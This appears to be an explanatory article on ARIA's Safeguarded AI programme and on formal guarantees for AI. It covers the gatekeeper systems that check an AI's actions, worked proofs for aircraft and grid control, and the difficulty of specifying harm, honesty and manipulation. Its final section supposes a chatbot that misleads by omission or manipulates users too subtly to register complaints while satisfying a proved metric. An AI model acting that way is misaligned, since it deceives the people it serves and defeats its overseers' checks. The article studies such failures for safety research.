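The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched it, and it began work in mid-2024. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another system's proposed actions against a world model and a safety specification. Researchers would then demonstrate it on problems such as balancing an energy grid or designing clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine British teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

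That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools that any AI model could use to write and check formal models and proofs.

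ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, faster AI progress had made secure software more urgent and had undermined the original plan. ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chatbot. That would reduce the risk much less now that dangerous models are openly available, because anyone can run an open model without a gatekeeper. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. Her revised statement of its aims, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

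None of these reasons shows that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. But after the change, one of the best-funded attempts to find out whether they are possible will produce evidence mostly about software.

By December 2026, the programme had funded groundwork that included 22 projects on the theory of world models, specifications and proofs. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. ARIA is also inviting further teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

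The physical projects from the first round are continuing, but ARIA has not reported a proved guarantee for any physical system in use. The project it describes in most detail concerns the supply of medicines. That project's team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and begun working with companies. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

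Ammann agrees with the critics on some important points. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions instead. Her list of unsolved problems includes how a regulator could know that a proof is about the system a company actually runs. Dickson asked the same question about the machine in front of the buyer.

Verified software can protect a physical system without a model of how that system behaves. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. The proofs covered the software, not whether the helicopter would fly safely. In 2025 Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as the next demonstration. It would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic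 control, which once used dedicated wires.

### Where a world model is credible

A guarantee about physical behaviour is most plausible when a few well-measured quantities decide what happens. For example, a 2015 proof by Jeannin and colleagues covers a collision avoidance system that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The proof identifies the positions and speeds from which following an instruction keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet vertically. The researchers compared these results with a version of the real system and found situations in which its instructions were not safe by this standard.

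The proof assumes that the pilot responds within a certain time and climbs or descends hard enough, and that the other aircraft doesn't change course. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and will meet in 20 seconds. One pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs at 25 feet per second, so that aircraft is 375 feet above the other when they pass. If the other pilot does the same, the two aircraft are still at the same height when they meet. Engineers can make this less likely by having the two aircraft's systems coordinate, so that one advises its pilot to climb and the other advises its pilot to descend.

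A simplified power grid shows how a short proof can cover an unlimited period. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency drifts when supply and demand don't match. Let x be the difference from 50 hertz, and suppose that a controller removes a fifth of it every second while new disturbances add or subtract up to 0.02. If x is between −0.1 and 0.1, then a second later its size is at most

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1.

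It is therefore still in the same range, so the same argument applies to every later second. But if a power station fails and causes a disturbance of 0.05, x can reach 0.13, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A real grid has far more quantities to track, and its controller might be a neural network. Ammann warns that directly proving that such a network keeps the grid stable may not be feasible. She suggests having AI search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that implies the grid stays stable and is much easier to check than to find. In the example above, the certificate is the range from −0.1 to 0.1, which anyone can check with one line of arithmetic, regardless of how it was found.

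The grid's operators can also check the model's assumptions while the system runs. They can calculate the size of each disturbance from two successive measurements and switch to a backup controller if a disturbance exceeds 0.02. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, and note that turning off the main controller may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. The backup needs its own guarantee, based on weaker assumptions.

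Self-driving cars are harder to prove safe because they share the road with people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that a car obeys a ranked set of rules in specified traffic situations, and a smaller set in all others. Engineers can define a safe distance between the car and a person, but nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers would have to assume how often the camera fails to detect someone. Dickson expects formal methods to help make cars safer and save lives, but not to produce a proof that a car will never crash.

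### Harm, honesty and manipulation

People broadly agree on what counts as failure for an aircraft or a power grid, but many of the properties they most want from advanced AI have no such definition. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm. They assign each outcome a score between 0 and 1, and each situation a default score, which is the score one would normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

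Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, and the patient's health score ends up at 0.4. If the default is 0.7 and advice to see a doctor would have led to 0.8, the chatbot caused harm. If the patient was already very ill, someone might set the default at 0.3. The same advice then causes no harm by this definition, although advice to see a doctor would have doubled the patient's score. Lean could check the arithmetic in both cases, but people have to choose the default and the scores, and the world model has to predict what the patient would have done after different advice. Dalrymple and colleagues describe applying their definition in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

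A proof that a chatbot never lies would need an exact account of what the chatbot believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. Nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs from a large network. A developer could instead try to prove that everything the chatbot says is true, but then the specification would need a complete and correct list of facts. The chatbot could also mislead people without saying anything false, for example by mentioning only the benefits of an investment.

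Manipulation is even harder to define. A doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate statistics and a salesperson who frightens a customer into buying insurance may use much the same method. Whether either is manipulating the other person depends on their intentions, what the other person understands, and which kinds of influence one considers fair. A model of the effects would also have to include everyone the AI system's words reach. Dickson notes that someone might post a chatbot's answer on social media, put it in a political speech, or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot know in advance whose mind to model.

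Developers can replace these ideas with something measurable, such as how often users later say that a chatbot pressured them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may work well until a system starts to optimize for it. A chatbot required to keep these complaints below 1 per cent could treat people fairly, or it could influence them too subtly for them to notice. A proof that complaints stay below the limit would be valid in both cases.

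Ammann treats the choice of specifications as partly a social problem, and ARIA has sought researchers in economics, law and politics to study how the people affected could take part in that choice. Those people may agree on rules for particular uses even if they never agree on a general definition. For example, a bank could require its chatbot to state the fees before any customer signs a contract, and a program could enforce this exactly. But a chatbot that always followed this rule could still persuade customers to take out loans they can't afford.
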